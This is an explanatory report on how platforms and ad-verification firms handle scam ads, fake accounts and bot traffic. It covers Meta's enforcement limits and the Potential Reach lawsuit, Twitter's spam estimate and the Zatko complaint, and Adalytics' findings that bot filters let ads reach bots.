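False positives are an innocent reason to give large advertisers a higher limit. If the detector wrongly flags one honest ad in a thousand, an advertiser that runs 500,000 ads will collect about 500 undeserved strikes, while one that runs 100 will probably collect none. A limit based on the share of an advertiser's ads that broke the rules would solve this problem fairly. The documents tie the higher limit to accounts that spend more, which suggests that revenue mattered, although big spenders usually run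 more ads too. The limit of eight is harder to explain as caution, because eight false accusations of financial fraud against one small advertiser would be very unlikely unless the detector kept misclassifying something that all the advertiser's ads had in common. Stone's printed replies do not address the strike limits.

Large campaigns could run for a long time under rules like these. Four that Meta removed in 2025 had together been bringing in $67 million a month. That year an employee began sending colleagues a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most scam complaints from users in the past week. More than six months after one report, Reuters checked five accounts from it and found two still active, one of them advertising unlicensed online casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them. Five accounts are too few to estimate how often this happened,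 but an employee had singled out all five by name.

Some scams got through because Meta's rules did not cover them, including most of the 146 examples from the Singapore police. In April 2025 staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

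In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience. Managers told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams could upset public figures and advertisers, reducing engagement and revenue. A fake investment firm that didn't impersonate a celebrity or big brand could take as much from its victims, but it threatened Meta's income less.

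The software that chooses which ads to show people made the problem worse because it learns from clicks. A person who had clicked on one scam ad was likely to see more, so a scam ad that got past the detector would tend to reach the people most likely to respond to it.

### Why flagged ads from Chinese agencies stayed up

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. The agencies find the advertisers, run the ads through their own accounts and earn a commission of roughly 10%. They also share accounts with smaller agencies, so Meta often does not know whose ads it is showing.

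Meta often takes down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as the detector flags it. But under a policy that staff called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention", flagged ads from the top Chinese agencies kept running until a human reviewed them. That could take days, and might never happen if reviewers were busy. Staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives", because an ad could reach a huge audience before anyone reviewed it.

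Human review is a sensible protection against a detector's mistakes. A reseller that runs thousands of honest ads could lose a lot of business if software wrongly took them down, and the phrase "mistake prevention" suggests that Meta wanted to avoid this. But Meta could have paused flagged ads during the review or set a deadline for it. Instead, it left the people who saw the ads to bear all the harm from slow reviews. Fraudsters also had a reason to buy access to protected accounts, because the protection came with the account. Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, promised customers on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". Horwitz bought his own test ads through such accounts.

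In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its business in China produced so much banned advertising. The consultants reported that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were fostering systemic corruption in that market. They found that buying accounts was "trivially easy" and that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. They also reported that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. A specialist who places such ads told a consultant posing as a customer that breaking the rules "doesn't make much difference for us". In a separate review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade, Meta staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

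After Reuters asked about agencies that openly offered to break Meta's rules, the company deleted its public directory of certified partners. Stone said Meta was reviewing the certification programme. He also said it reduces commissions for Chinese partners that run too many violating ads and has cut off some agencies.

### The China crackdown

In 2024 Meta's advertising revenue from China passed $18 billion, more than a tenth of the company's total. Meta calculated that about 19% of its China revenue, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that roughly a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms worldwide came from China. In April 2024, staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed "to make significant investment to reduce growing harm".

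Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, and in the second half of 2024 the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Managers then asked the team to pause because of what a late 2024 document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and shelved other anti-scam measures that had looked effective in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

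The share fell when Meta enforced its rules harder and rose again when it stopped, which is better evidence that enforcement lowered the share than a fall alone would be. But this was not a designed experiment, and other things changed at the same time.

One of them may have been the amount of honest advertising. Shein and Temu, two online retailers not accused of the fraud in the documents, together spent $17 million a day on Meta's platforms in mid-2024, about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. If they had cut their spending in 2025, banned ads would have made up a larger share of the remaining revenue, even with no new fraud. This can't explain the whole rebound, though, because the share would have risen from 9% to only about 14% even if both retailers had stopped advertising.

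The comparison is also difficult because the 9% dates from late 2024, when honest shops advertise heavily for Christmas. China's October "Golden Week" holiday falls in the same period, and Meta staff had noticed that scam rates on its platforms drop worldwide while Chinese fraudsters are on holiday. A comparison with the same months of 2025 would have been fairer.

It's also unclear which measure had the largest effect. Horwitz and Tham describe new agencies bringing in a flood of banned ads after the crackdown. But in late 2024 the agencies Meta had newly verified were bringing in only $240 million a year, and half of their ads broke the rules. That half comes to about $120 million, while a rise from 9% to 16% of $18 billion is about $1.3 billion. Unless the new agencies grew very quickly, most of the fraud came back through older ones. According to Stone, Meta stopped verifying new Chinese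 agencies again in late 2024 because so many of them misbehaved.

Even with these doubts, the episode is strong evidence that Meta could have stopped much more of the fraud. Some scammers would have found ways around the special team in time, but they had not done so when Meta disbanded it. The number of honest Chinese sellers the team blocked is unknown, so the crackdown may have done harm that the 9% does not reflect.

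Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams "to redouble efforts to reduce them all across the globe, including in China". That is hard to reconcile with the managers' February 2025 plan to hold China's share of global harm steady. Stone also said that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them, but he did not say how many got through.

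Rob Leathern, a former senior director of product management at Facebook, told Reuters that such levels of abusive advertising "are not defensible". He left in 2020 and had no part in the 2024 decisions, so this is an informed outsider's opinion.

### Did Meta limit enforcement to protect its revenue?

In several of the documents, Meta's staff treated money from scammers as something to protect, though the company disputes what some of these documents mean. Fear of wrongful bans alone could explain the 95% threshold, the human check on flagged ads from trusted partners, and the higher strike limit for advertisers with many ads, but it would not explain protecting that money.

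According to a February document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed, in the first half of 2025, to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta's revenue was $90 billion in those six months, so the limit came to about $135 million. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote, adding that the company had "specific revenue guardrails". The limit counted revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, which would make sense as a guard against wrongful bans. But it also counted revenue lost from scam ads, so even a team that made no mistakes could reach it.

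The effect of the $135 million limit depends on how much revenue Meta recovers by selling banned scammers' ad slots to other advertisers. Staff estimated in November 2024 that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or a public figure. If Meta lost all the revenue from each ad it removed, it could remove less than 4% of these ads before reaching the limit. But when a scammer leaves an auction, the next bidder takes the slot. If Meta recovered four-fifths of the revenue that way, it could remove about 19%.

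Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. Reuters does not describe the team stopping when it reached the figure, so it is unclear how strictly managers applied it. Even as a projection, the figure shows that managers considered the loss of scam revenue when they planned enforcement.

Managers also compared that revenue with regulatory fines for scam ads, which Meta considered certain and expected to total up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document stated that the $3.5 billion from six months of higher-risk ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". With penalties of at most $1 billion against $7 billion a year in revenue, *H*, the operator's net cost of keeping an abuser, is negative unless lost goodwill costs Meta billions. Meta banned some advertisers even though comparing revenue with fines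 alone would give it no reason to, so other considerations must have mattered, perhaps including its reputation with users and honest advertisers.

According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to vet advertisers more closely only when regulation was imminent. The October 2024 plan for Zuckerberg concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Stone denied that it was company policy to act only when forced to, and said that Meta had set "aggressive targets to drive down scam activity in countries where it was greatest". The two ways of choosing countries could overlap, since regulators are more likely to act where scams are common. But under the plan that Reuters described, a country with many victims and a weak regulator would have to wait for enforcement.

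In May 2025, Meta staff sampled Chinese ads during a rise in violations. They found 800 accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in the previous month, and more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled the accounts. Another said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high".

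The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts that human reviewers had found to be running overwhelmingly banned ads. Those accounts brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. Before closing them, safety staff wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth did not object, "given the revenue impact". They expected the advertisers to return through other accounts, writing, "It's likely the revenue will return".

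Fear of wrongful bans can explain why the team did not close all 800 accounts, since some of them probably ran honest ads as well, but not why staff needed the growth team's approval to close accounts that human reviewers had already checked. Stone said the document's numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. In the replies that Reuters printed, he did not dispute the quoted reason.

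The documents also contain evidence in Meta's favor. Managers congratulated staff who had reduced scams, and a 2024 plan aimed to cut scam ads by as much as half in certain markets. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% worldwide in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year. A fall of that size probably reflects some real improvement. But user reports are an imperfect measure because people who get no response may stop reporting, and in 2023 Meta's staff had estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected nearly all valid reports of scam messages. Scam ads could also have rebounded in China while falling worldwide, if enforcement improved enough elsewhere.

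### What Meta changed in 2026

In March 2026 Meta launched new tools against scams on Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp. When a new contact's messages on Messenger resemble a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, Meta warns the user and offers to have an AI system review the chat, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta reports in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) that in 2025 it took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to criminal scam centres. Meta has little reason to hold back on this work, because a scammer who sends private messages isn't paying for ads.

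The main change for paid ads is that Meta is verifying the identity of more advertisers. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and the company aims for 90% by the end of 2026. The rest would come from businesses it considers low-risk. When The Record asked why it did not aim for 100%, Meta said that verification works best in a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

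Verification makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name, so each ban is more effective, but it does not change the score at which Meta bans someone. Meta also still has to judge which unverified businesses are low-risk, and any mistakes will let scammers avoid the check.

The share of revenue is also a poor measure of how many advertisers have passed the check. On November 19, 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of its advertisers had passed, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). A few big brands account for much of any platform's income, so Meta could verify the advertisers behind most of its revenue and still leave many small ones unchecked.

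On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said that Meta did not put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers, often automatically, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting the ads. It also found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram.

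The Commission's investigators drew on more than the Reuters stories, including Meta's replies to their questions, complaints from Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities, and public evidence. The finding is not final, and Meta can still inspect the file and respond. The company "firmly" rejected the finding, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

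## Have platforms counted fake accounts as real users because the larger number paid?

In a class action that began in 2018, advertisers accuse Meta of profiting from fake and duplicate accounts that made its audience look larger. Twitter's former security chief made a related accusation in 2022. The evidence of a revenue motive is stronger against Meta, though no jury has heard it. At Twitter, even the whistleblower's allegations suggest that executives had good reason to keep bots out of their published user count and little reason to count them anywhere else.

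### People and accounts

Businesses buy ads on Facebook and Instagram through Ads Manager. From August 2015 to October 2021, the period in dispute, it showed each advertiser a number called Potential Reach, which Meta described as an estimate of how many people the ad could reach. The number started at more than 200 million for all adults in the United States and shrank as the advertiser narrowed the audience by age, place or interests.

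Meta calculated Potential Reach from accounts, which always outnumber people. As Judge Sidney Thomas explained in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, clubs and businesses have accounts, some people have several, and people and bots create fake ones. Even a perfect detector of fake accounts would leave the number too high, because someone with a personal profile and a second one for a hobby would still count as two people.

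The lawsuit drew on a report by the Video Advertising Bureau, an industry organisation, which found that Facebook's estimates exceeded the population in every US state. The two lead plaintiffs were DZ Reserve, an online retailer that spent over $1 million on 740 campaigns, and Cain Maxwell, who sold firearm mounts and spent about $379.

### How a larger audience could raise prices

Meta charged advertisers for views or clicks, not for Potential Reach. The plaintiffs argue that the number raised prices anyway, because advertisers used it to set their budgets. A shop that wants to reach a tenth of its audience will budget more if it thinks the audience is larger. Meta sells views by auction, so larger budgets push up the price for all advertisers.

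Suppose Meta can show a million ads a week in some town, and ten shops each spend $1,000 a week on them. A thousand views then cost about $10. If an inflated audience figure leads five of the shops to raise their budgets to $1,200, the ten shops together spend $11,000 on the same million views, and the price rises to about $11. The other five shops get 9% fewer views for their money, even if they never looked at Potential Reach. Every invoice is accurate, and Meta earns 10% more. Meta might show more ads when demand rises, which would limit the price increase.

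The plaintiffs planned to prove this with four expert witnesses. A statistician measured the inflation, a survey expert tested how advertisers' budgets responded to it, an auction theorist worked out the effect on prices, and an economist estimated the total damages. Each relied on the previous expert's work, so a mistake in the survey would affect the damages estimate.

That sum is unclear. In 2022 Judge James Donato, citing the plaintiffs' own filing, put the price premium at no more than $32 per advertiser. By 2025 the plaintiffs were claiming that 11 million advertisers had overpaid by billions of dollars. At $32 each, the total would be about $350 million, so either the estimate grew a great deal or the two figures measure different things.

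### What Meta's staff wrote about the number

Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025), written for the advertisers suing Meta, quotes internal messages about the company's Potential Reach figure. According to the brief, Meta considered a model that would have reduced the inflation but decided against it because of the severe "revenue impact". The product manager for Potential Reach replied that this was "revenue we should have never made" because it came from wrong data. Other employees proposed telling advertisers that the figure measured accounts rather than people. The chief revenue officer objected that the "people-based narrative" was key to what Meta offered.

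Alex Schultz, Meta's vice president of analytics, wrote that more than 10% of the "people" Meta counted were fake or duplicate accounts, so its reach figures must be wrong by at least that much. The plaintiffs' statistician, Charles Cowan, estimated an average error of about 50% worldwide and 35% to 50% in the United States. At the U.S. rate, 200 million accounts would belong to between 133 million and 148 million people. Schultz gave a minimum, so both could be right. The law firm Cohen Milstein's case page, *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, still includes the plaintiffs' original allegation that Meta might overstate its reach by 200% to 400%, which is far more than Cowan estimated.

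Another expert, Atif Hashmi, examined Meta's source code. The plaintiffs say he will testify that it contained tools that would have filtered out many fake and duplicate accounts, and that Meta never activated them. The objection about revenue is still the plaintiffs' best evidence of motive, because it has nothing to do with accuracy. The unused tools are weaker evidence, because an engineer can have a good reason to leave such a filter off. Software that merges duplicate accounts will sometimes merge the accounts of two sisters who share a phone.

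The brief argues for one side, using short quotations that lawyers chose to persuade a jury. Donato, who had seen some of the documents, wrote in 2022 that several showed Meta knew its estimate did not accurately reflect the number of people. But he was deciding whether the advertisers could sue as a group, and he left the question of fraud to the trial.

### Meta's defence

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, Meta said Potential Reach was an initial estimate that it never used for billing. It said Ads Manager also displayed a separate, usually much smaller estimate of how many people would see the ad each day, and that advertisers could track actual results once a campaign began. Meta also said it had told advertisers that Potential Reach was not meant to match census figures, and that during the period covered by the lawsuit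 it had added that fake accounts and the number of accounts per person could affect the estimate.

Both sides agree that Meta tried to remove fake accounts and avoid counting linked Facebook and Instagram accounts twice, but they disagree about how many extra accounts remained. Meta's expert found that the gap between people and accounts was trivial for narrowly targeted campaigns. He criticised Cowan for assuming that fake and duplicate accounts were spread evenly across audiences, when Meta's data showed they were not.

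Meta also argued that many advertisers ignored Potential Reach and looked only at sales or visits to their websites. The plaintiffs' own survey found that 21% of advertisers set lower budgets when Potential Reach was higher, the opposite of what the plaintiffs' theory predicts. This weakens the claim that everyone relied on the number in the same way. It weakens the claim about prices less, because prices would still rise if the other advertisers increased their budgets by more than this group cut theirs.

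The appeals court split over whether the size of the gap mattered. The two-judge majority held that the alleged misrepresentation was Meta's use of "people" to mean accounts, which was the same for every advertiser. Judge Danielle Forrest dissented, noting that the gap ranged from 1% to 50% and that a jury could therefore find that Meta had misled some advertisers and not others.

Meta had already won a related case about billing. An advertiser called dotStrategy sued over ads that Facebook had shown to fake accounts, and Judge William Alsup ruled that Facebook had never promised not to charge for such views, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Advertiser's Battle With Facebook Over Phony Accounts*. The appeals court agreed in November 2022 (Daily Journal's *Meta didn't misrepresent ad charges, circuit affirms* (2022)). Fake accounts could therefore earn Meta money through billed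 views as well as by making the audience look larger, but its legal exposure over Potential Reach comes from describing accounts as people.

### A trial that has not happened

The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025, and Donato scheduled a jury trial for October 14. In August, Meta asked him to send most of the advertisers to private, individual arbitration, which its terms had required since May 2018. In early October, before he had ruled in writing, Meta went to the appeals court and accused him of "effectively denying" the request, Courthouse News reported.

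Donato cancelled the trial date on October 6. Cohen Milstein blames Meta's appeal, but in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025), Donato wrote that he cancelled it because the federal government had run out of funding and he doubted that the court could sustain a jury trial. In the same order, dated December 2, he rejected Meta's request for arbitration, finding that the company had given up its right to arbitrate by fighting in court for seven years and mentioning arbitration once.

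Meta appealed again, arguing that litigating against the two lead plaintiffs did not forfeit its right to arbitrate with millions of others. The appeals court had not set a hearing date when MediaPost published *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* in 2026. The law firm's case page lists no ruling after the December 2025 order. If Meta wins, most of the claims will probably disappear, since few advertisers would pay a lawyer to recover $32.

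### How Twitter arrived at less than 5%

In 2019 Twitter switched from reporting monthly active accounts to reporting "monetizable daily active users", or mDAU. This measure counted the people, organisations and other accounts that logged in on a given day through a site or app able to show ads. Twitter told investors it estimated that fewer than 5% of these accounts were spam. In May 2022 Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company, said the deal was on hold until he saw the calculations behind that estimate.

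Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, explained the method in a series of tweets on May 16. Every quarter, staff randomly sampled thousands of the accounts that Twitter had counted as mDAU. More than one person judged whether each account was spam under Twitter's rules. They used public information and private data, such as the account's internet address, phone number and activity. Agrawal said outsiders could not repeat the exercise because they lacked the private data and didn't know which accounts Twitter had counted.

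Reviewing a random sample of accounts is a sound way to estimate the share that reviewers would identify as spam. If reviewers found spam in 4.5% of a random sample of 5,000 accounts, the margin of error from sampling would be only about 0.6 percentage points. But the estimate would leave out any bots that fooled the reviewers, and a larger sample would not fix that.

But Musk had asked about users in general, and Twitter sampled only the accounts that had already passed its filters. Suppose a network has 100 million active accounts, of which 22.8 million are bots. The company leaves another 10 million out of its user count because they belong to real people it can't show ads to. It also uses software to try to leave out the bots. The table uses invented numbers to show the two percentages for three versions of the software.

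| Bots the software misses | Spam among counted users | Bots among all active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.8% |
| 2.8 million | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| 5.6 million | 7.7% | 22.8% |

With 2.8 million missed bots, the company could truthfully report less than 5% spam while bots made up more than a fifth of the active accounts on its network. If better software only left bots out of the count, it would lower the published figure without removing any from the network.

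### What Zatko alleged

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker known as "Mudge", ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until Agrawal dismissed him in January 2022. That July his lawyers sent a complaint to the US securities regulator, the FTC and the Justice Department. Most of it is about security, but one part is titled "Lying about Bots to Elon Musk" (Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022)).

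Zatko's lawyers argue that executives had reason to keep bots out of mDAU because advertisers used the number to judge how well their ads worked. Bots do not buy things, so including them would have made the ads look less effective and might have sent advertisers elsewhere. The lawyers also wrote that Twitter was "already doing a decent job" of excluding spam bots. A commentator quoted by Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Zatko's evidence supports the under-5% estimate that Musk was attacking.

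Zatko's lawyers wrote that mDAU left out millions of active accounts, that users encountered these accounts anyway, and that executives had little or no personal reason to measure how many were bots. In early 2021 Zatko asked the head of site integrity, the team responsible for fighting spam, how many spam bots there were. The answer was "we don't really know". The team said it did not know how to measure them, was too busy with emergencies, and worked for senior managers who did not want an accurate count. Zatko says another source later told him that managers did not want one because they feared it would hurt Twitter's image and value if it became public.

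The complaint also states that executives' bonuses, which could exceed $10 million, depended on growth in mDAU. According to Commsrisk, Twitter acknowledged that user growth was a factor but said that others, such as revenue growth, mattered more. A bonus for user growth gives executives a reason to count bots as users, even though they also have a reason to exclude them.

A dispute over one of Twitter's bot checks may show that incentive. When software suspected an account of being a bot, it blocked the account from posting until the owner entered a code sent to a phone. Zatko says that executives responsible for growing mDAU proposed switching this check off several times, and that the head of site integrity pleaded with Zatko to stop them. Research he commissioned found that the check blocked more than 10 million to 12 million bots a month, with false positives below 1%, though he was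 unsure whether the number was monthly or weekly. The executive who made the proposal while Zatko was there said he had heard from real users who were locked out. Even a 1% error rate would lock out more than 100,000 real users a month, so his complaint was genuine, though he also had a target to meet.

Zatko witnessed some of what he alleges, including a 2021 board committee meeting where he recalls an executive admitting that the company had "intentionally and knowingly deprioritized" the platform's health to pursue mDAU growth. But he heard the explanation about image and value second-hand. A consultancy's 2021 report supports his account of an understaffed team with poor tools, though he had commissioned it.

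His lawyers proposed replacing Twitter's estimate with a simple ratio of the accounts outside mDAU to all active accounts. They acknowledged that this would mix bots with real people whom Twitter couldn't sell ads against. In the example above, it would give 30%, which is too high. For an honest count, Twitter would have had to sample all its active accounts the way it already sampled mDAU. Zatko's three-year plan for Twitter, which he says the board approved, included measuring spam bots properly, but he lost his job before he could carry it out.

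### What X reports now

The complaint gave Musk new arguments for his court fight with Twitter, due for trial in Delaware that October (Fortune (2022)). Musk completed the purchase the same month, so the trial never took place and the court did not rule on the bot allegations. The purchase also gave him control of the data he had been asking for.

Twitter, now called X, is part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which filed a prospectus on May 20, 2026 for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever (Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). In the filing, SpaceX counts "supported accounts" and defines one as "a human, bot or similar account" that logged in to X or to the company's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX warns that the total may include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active (Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy*).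 Chowdhry's *SpaceX* reports that the filing gives X roughly 550 million users.

The new definition avoids the mistake that got Meta sued, because nobody could read it as a count of people. But investors learn less from it than they did from Twitter's old estimate, because Twitter at least put an upper limit on the spam in its number and the definition of supported accounts sets none.

### Why the definition can matter more than the detector

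A platform can tune its results by choosing what to count, just as it can by choosing what to call abuse, and a test of its detector would not reveal either choice. An auditor could have tested Twitter's spam filter on thousands of known bots and found it excellent without learning what proportion of the network was bots. If the plaintiffs are right about the unused tools in Meta's code, an accuracy test would have missed that problem too, because the tools could have worked perfectly without changing Potential Reach.

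The two companies may have had different incentives because advertisers could check Twitter's audience figures more easily than Potential Reach. A Twitter advertiser could compare the size of the audience with the clicks and sales that followed, so counting bots would eventually have made Twitter's ads look bad. Most campaigns reach only part of their Potential Reach, so an advertiser whose ad reached 20,000 of a supposed 150,000 people had no way to discover that only 100,000 existed.

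## Do the companies paid to filter bots out of advertising let them through?

An advertiser that distrusts a seller's figures can pay another company to check them. The best-known of these companies, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, sell software that separates bots from people. On March 28, 2025, Adalytics, a smaller competitor, reported in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* that ads for thousands of brands had loaded in front of bots for at least five years, and that many of the ads appeared to come from advertisers using such filters. DoubleVerify answered that advertisers don't pay for every ad a bot loads. The ads did reach the bots, and the filters do less than many buyers believed, but how much money advertisers lost is still unknown.

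### Who earns money when the visitor is a bot

Software sells much of the advertising on news sites and blogs through auctions that finish while the page loads. A typical sale goes like this:

1. A visitor opens a page, and the website asks an ad exchange to sell an empty space on it.
2. The exchange sends a bid request, a short description of the page and the visitor, to several buying platforms, which bid for advertisers and their agencies.
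3. Each buying platform compares the request with its advertisers' instructions. If an advertiser has bought a pre-bid filter, the platform also looks the visitor up in the verification company's data and may decline to bid.
4. The winner's ad loads on the page, which the industry counts as one impression.
5. Code attached to the ad reports to the verification company, which judges whether a person or a bot loaded it.
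6. The buying platform bills the advertiser and pays the exchange, which keeps its share and pays the website.

Suppose bots load 1,000 ads, and the advertiser pays $5 for them plus 10 cents for verification. The table uses invented prices to show who ends up with the money.

| | Nobody notices the bots | The verification company notices afterwards and refunds only its own fee | The platform never bids, or everyone refunds the advertiser |
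|---|---|---|---|
| Website earns | $3.50 | $3.50 | $0 |
| Exchange earns | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 |
| Buying platform earns | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 |
| Verification company earns | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Advertiser pays | $5.10 | $5.00 | $0 |

If nobody notices the bots, every company in the chain earns money from them, including companies that played no part in sending them. In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, Jay Friedman, chief executive of the ad agency Goodway Group, said that advertisers would get their money back from the verification vendors, but not what they had spent on the ad space and data. When buyers demand refunds for the space, publishers end up paying, according to Jason White of the Arena Group, which runs sites such as Parade and Men's Journal. A website therefore has some reason to keep bots out, but only if it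 expects someone to catch them.

### What a fee per ad rewards

Rijo (2026) reports in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, citing the company's quarterly filing, that DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from advertisers rose 9% from a year earlier because it measured 11% more ads, although it earned 2% less for each one.

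IAS also sells pre-bid filtering. According to a guide by IAS and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, advertisers pay for it only on winning bids. IAS therefore earns a fee if the filter lets a bot through and the advertiser wins the auction, but nothing if the filter stops the bid.

This usually rewards the company only weakly for missing bots. When an advertiser with a fixed budget skips a page that a bot is loading, it bids on another page instead, and the verification company collects its fee there. A stricter filter costs the company money mainly when the audience is so narrow that the advertiser can't find enough other space. If such a campaign had to give up 2% of its ads because bots were loading them, the company would lose 2% of its fee.

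A larger problem is that the company earns the same fee whether its judgement is right or wrong. It benefits from accuracy only if customers notice it and renew their contracts, and advertisers can seldom tell from their sales how many bots a filter missed. Rijo reports that a smaller rival, FouAnalytics, has tried charging a flat $2 million a year for unlimited checks. That removes the incentive to run more checks, but it doesn't reward accuracy either.

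Verification companies also earn money from the sellers whose visitors they judge. Publishers and ad platforms paid DoubleVerify $18.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 9% of its revenue, and publishers paid IAS $15.7 million in the first quarter of 2024. HUMAN sells its pre-bid product to exchanges and buying platforms, not to advertisers or agencies, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). These customers earn more when a check passes more visitors, although they also want advertisers to trust what they sell. On this measure, HUMAN's ad business is more exposed to sellers' interests than that of DoubleVerify, which gets about 91% of its revenue from advertisers.

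### How the checks work

The Media Rating Council, the non-profit that accredits advertising measurement in the United States, divides invalid traffic into two classes in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). General invalid traffic is what a company can find by routine means, such as checking a visitor against a list. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or a lot of human work to find.

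A search engine's crawler is general invalid traffic because it identifies itself. Every browser sends websites a line of text, called the user agent, that names the browser and device, and a bot that isn't disguised puts its own name there. The advertising industry keeps a list of these bot names and a list of internet addresses that belong to data centres where bots run. Malware that loads pages on somebody's home computer is sophisticated invalid traffic because its user agent and address look like a real person's.

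The pre-bid check has to finish before the auction ends, usually within a few thousandths of a second, so the verification company does most of its detection in advance. Its code on websites and in ads collects visitors' IP addresses, user agents and device numbers, and the company works out which belong to bots. It lists those in a file or database that it updates at least every few minutes. When a bid request arrives, the exchange or buying platform looks up the visitor there and decides whether to go on with the sale. A bot that has just moved to a new address may not be listed yet.

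The exchange or buying platform also chooses which identifiers to compare. If it looks up the internet address but ignores the user agent, a bot that declares itself by name can pass. Sometimes the request doesn't include the user agent, because the industry's technical standard recommends sending it but doesn't require it. In the accredited products of DoubleVerify and HUMAN, the verification company only supplies the judgement and doesn't control whether anyone acts on it.

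The post-bid check can use more information because the ad has already loaded, so code attached to it can examine the browser directly. It can also take longer, since nobody is waiting for the result. The company marks each bot impression as invalid and excludes it from the number of ads the advertiser should pay for.

Accredited companies must check for bots after the bid, but filtering them out before it is optional. The Media Rating Council advises caution about pre-bid filtering, because a bot's operator can see that the bot isn't getting ads and try different disguises until it does. The council adds that pre-bid filtering can hide which websites attract the most bots. Advertisers still have a reason to want it, because they don't have to recover money afterward if the ad is blocked before they pay for it.

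### What Adalytics found

Researchers who study bots usually can't be certain which visitors are bots. Adalytics avoided this problem by collecting records from three organisations that run bots. Every visit in its data came from a bot, so any ad that loaded had gone to a bot.

| Bot | What it does | Does it declare itself? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Loads millions of pages a month from Google's data centres to record how websites are built | Yes, and the industry's list has included it since 2013 |
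| URLScan.io | Opens web pages to look for malicious ones | Usually not |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Visits about 7 million websites a month | No, and it sometimes uses home internet connections |

None of the three exists to commit ad fraud. Together, the records cover more than 2 million websites and more than seven years, and include ads for Procter & Gamble, Pfizer, JPMorgan Chase, the US Navy, the US Postal Service and the New York City Police. Adalytics also saw the Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, show ads for itself to bots. In 2017, the Trade Desk announced a partnership with HUMAN, then called White Ops, to block bot views before anyone bought them.

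Adalytics measured an error rate for one product, a tool that IAS sells to publishers. When a page opens, the tool sends the website a label for the visitor, human or bot, which is visible in the page's network traffic. URLScan's bot opened pages on more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024, and the tool labelled it human 77% of the time. For HTTP Archive's bot, which identifies itself as a bot, the rate from 2022 to 2024 was 16% in the study's results and 17% in its summary. The study gives no such rate for DoubleVerify or HUMAN.

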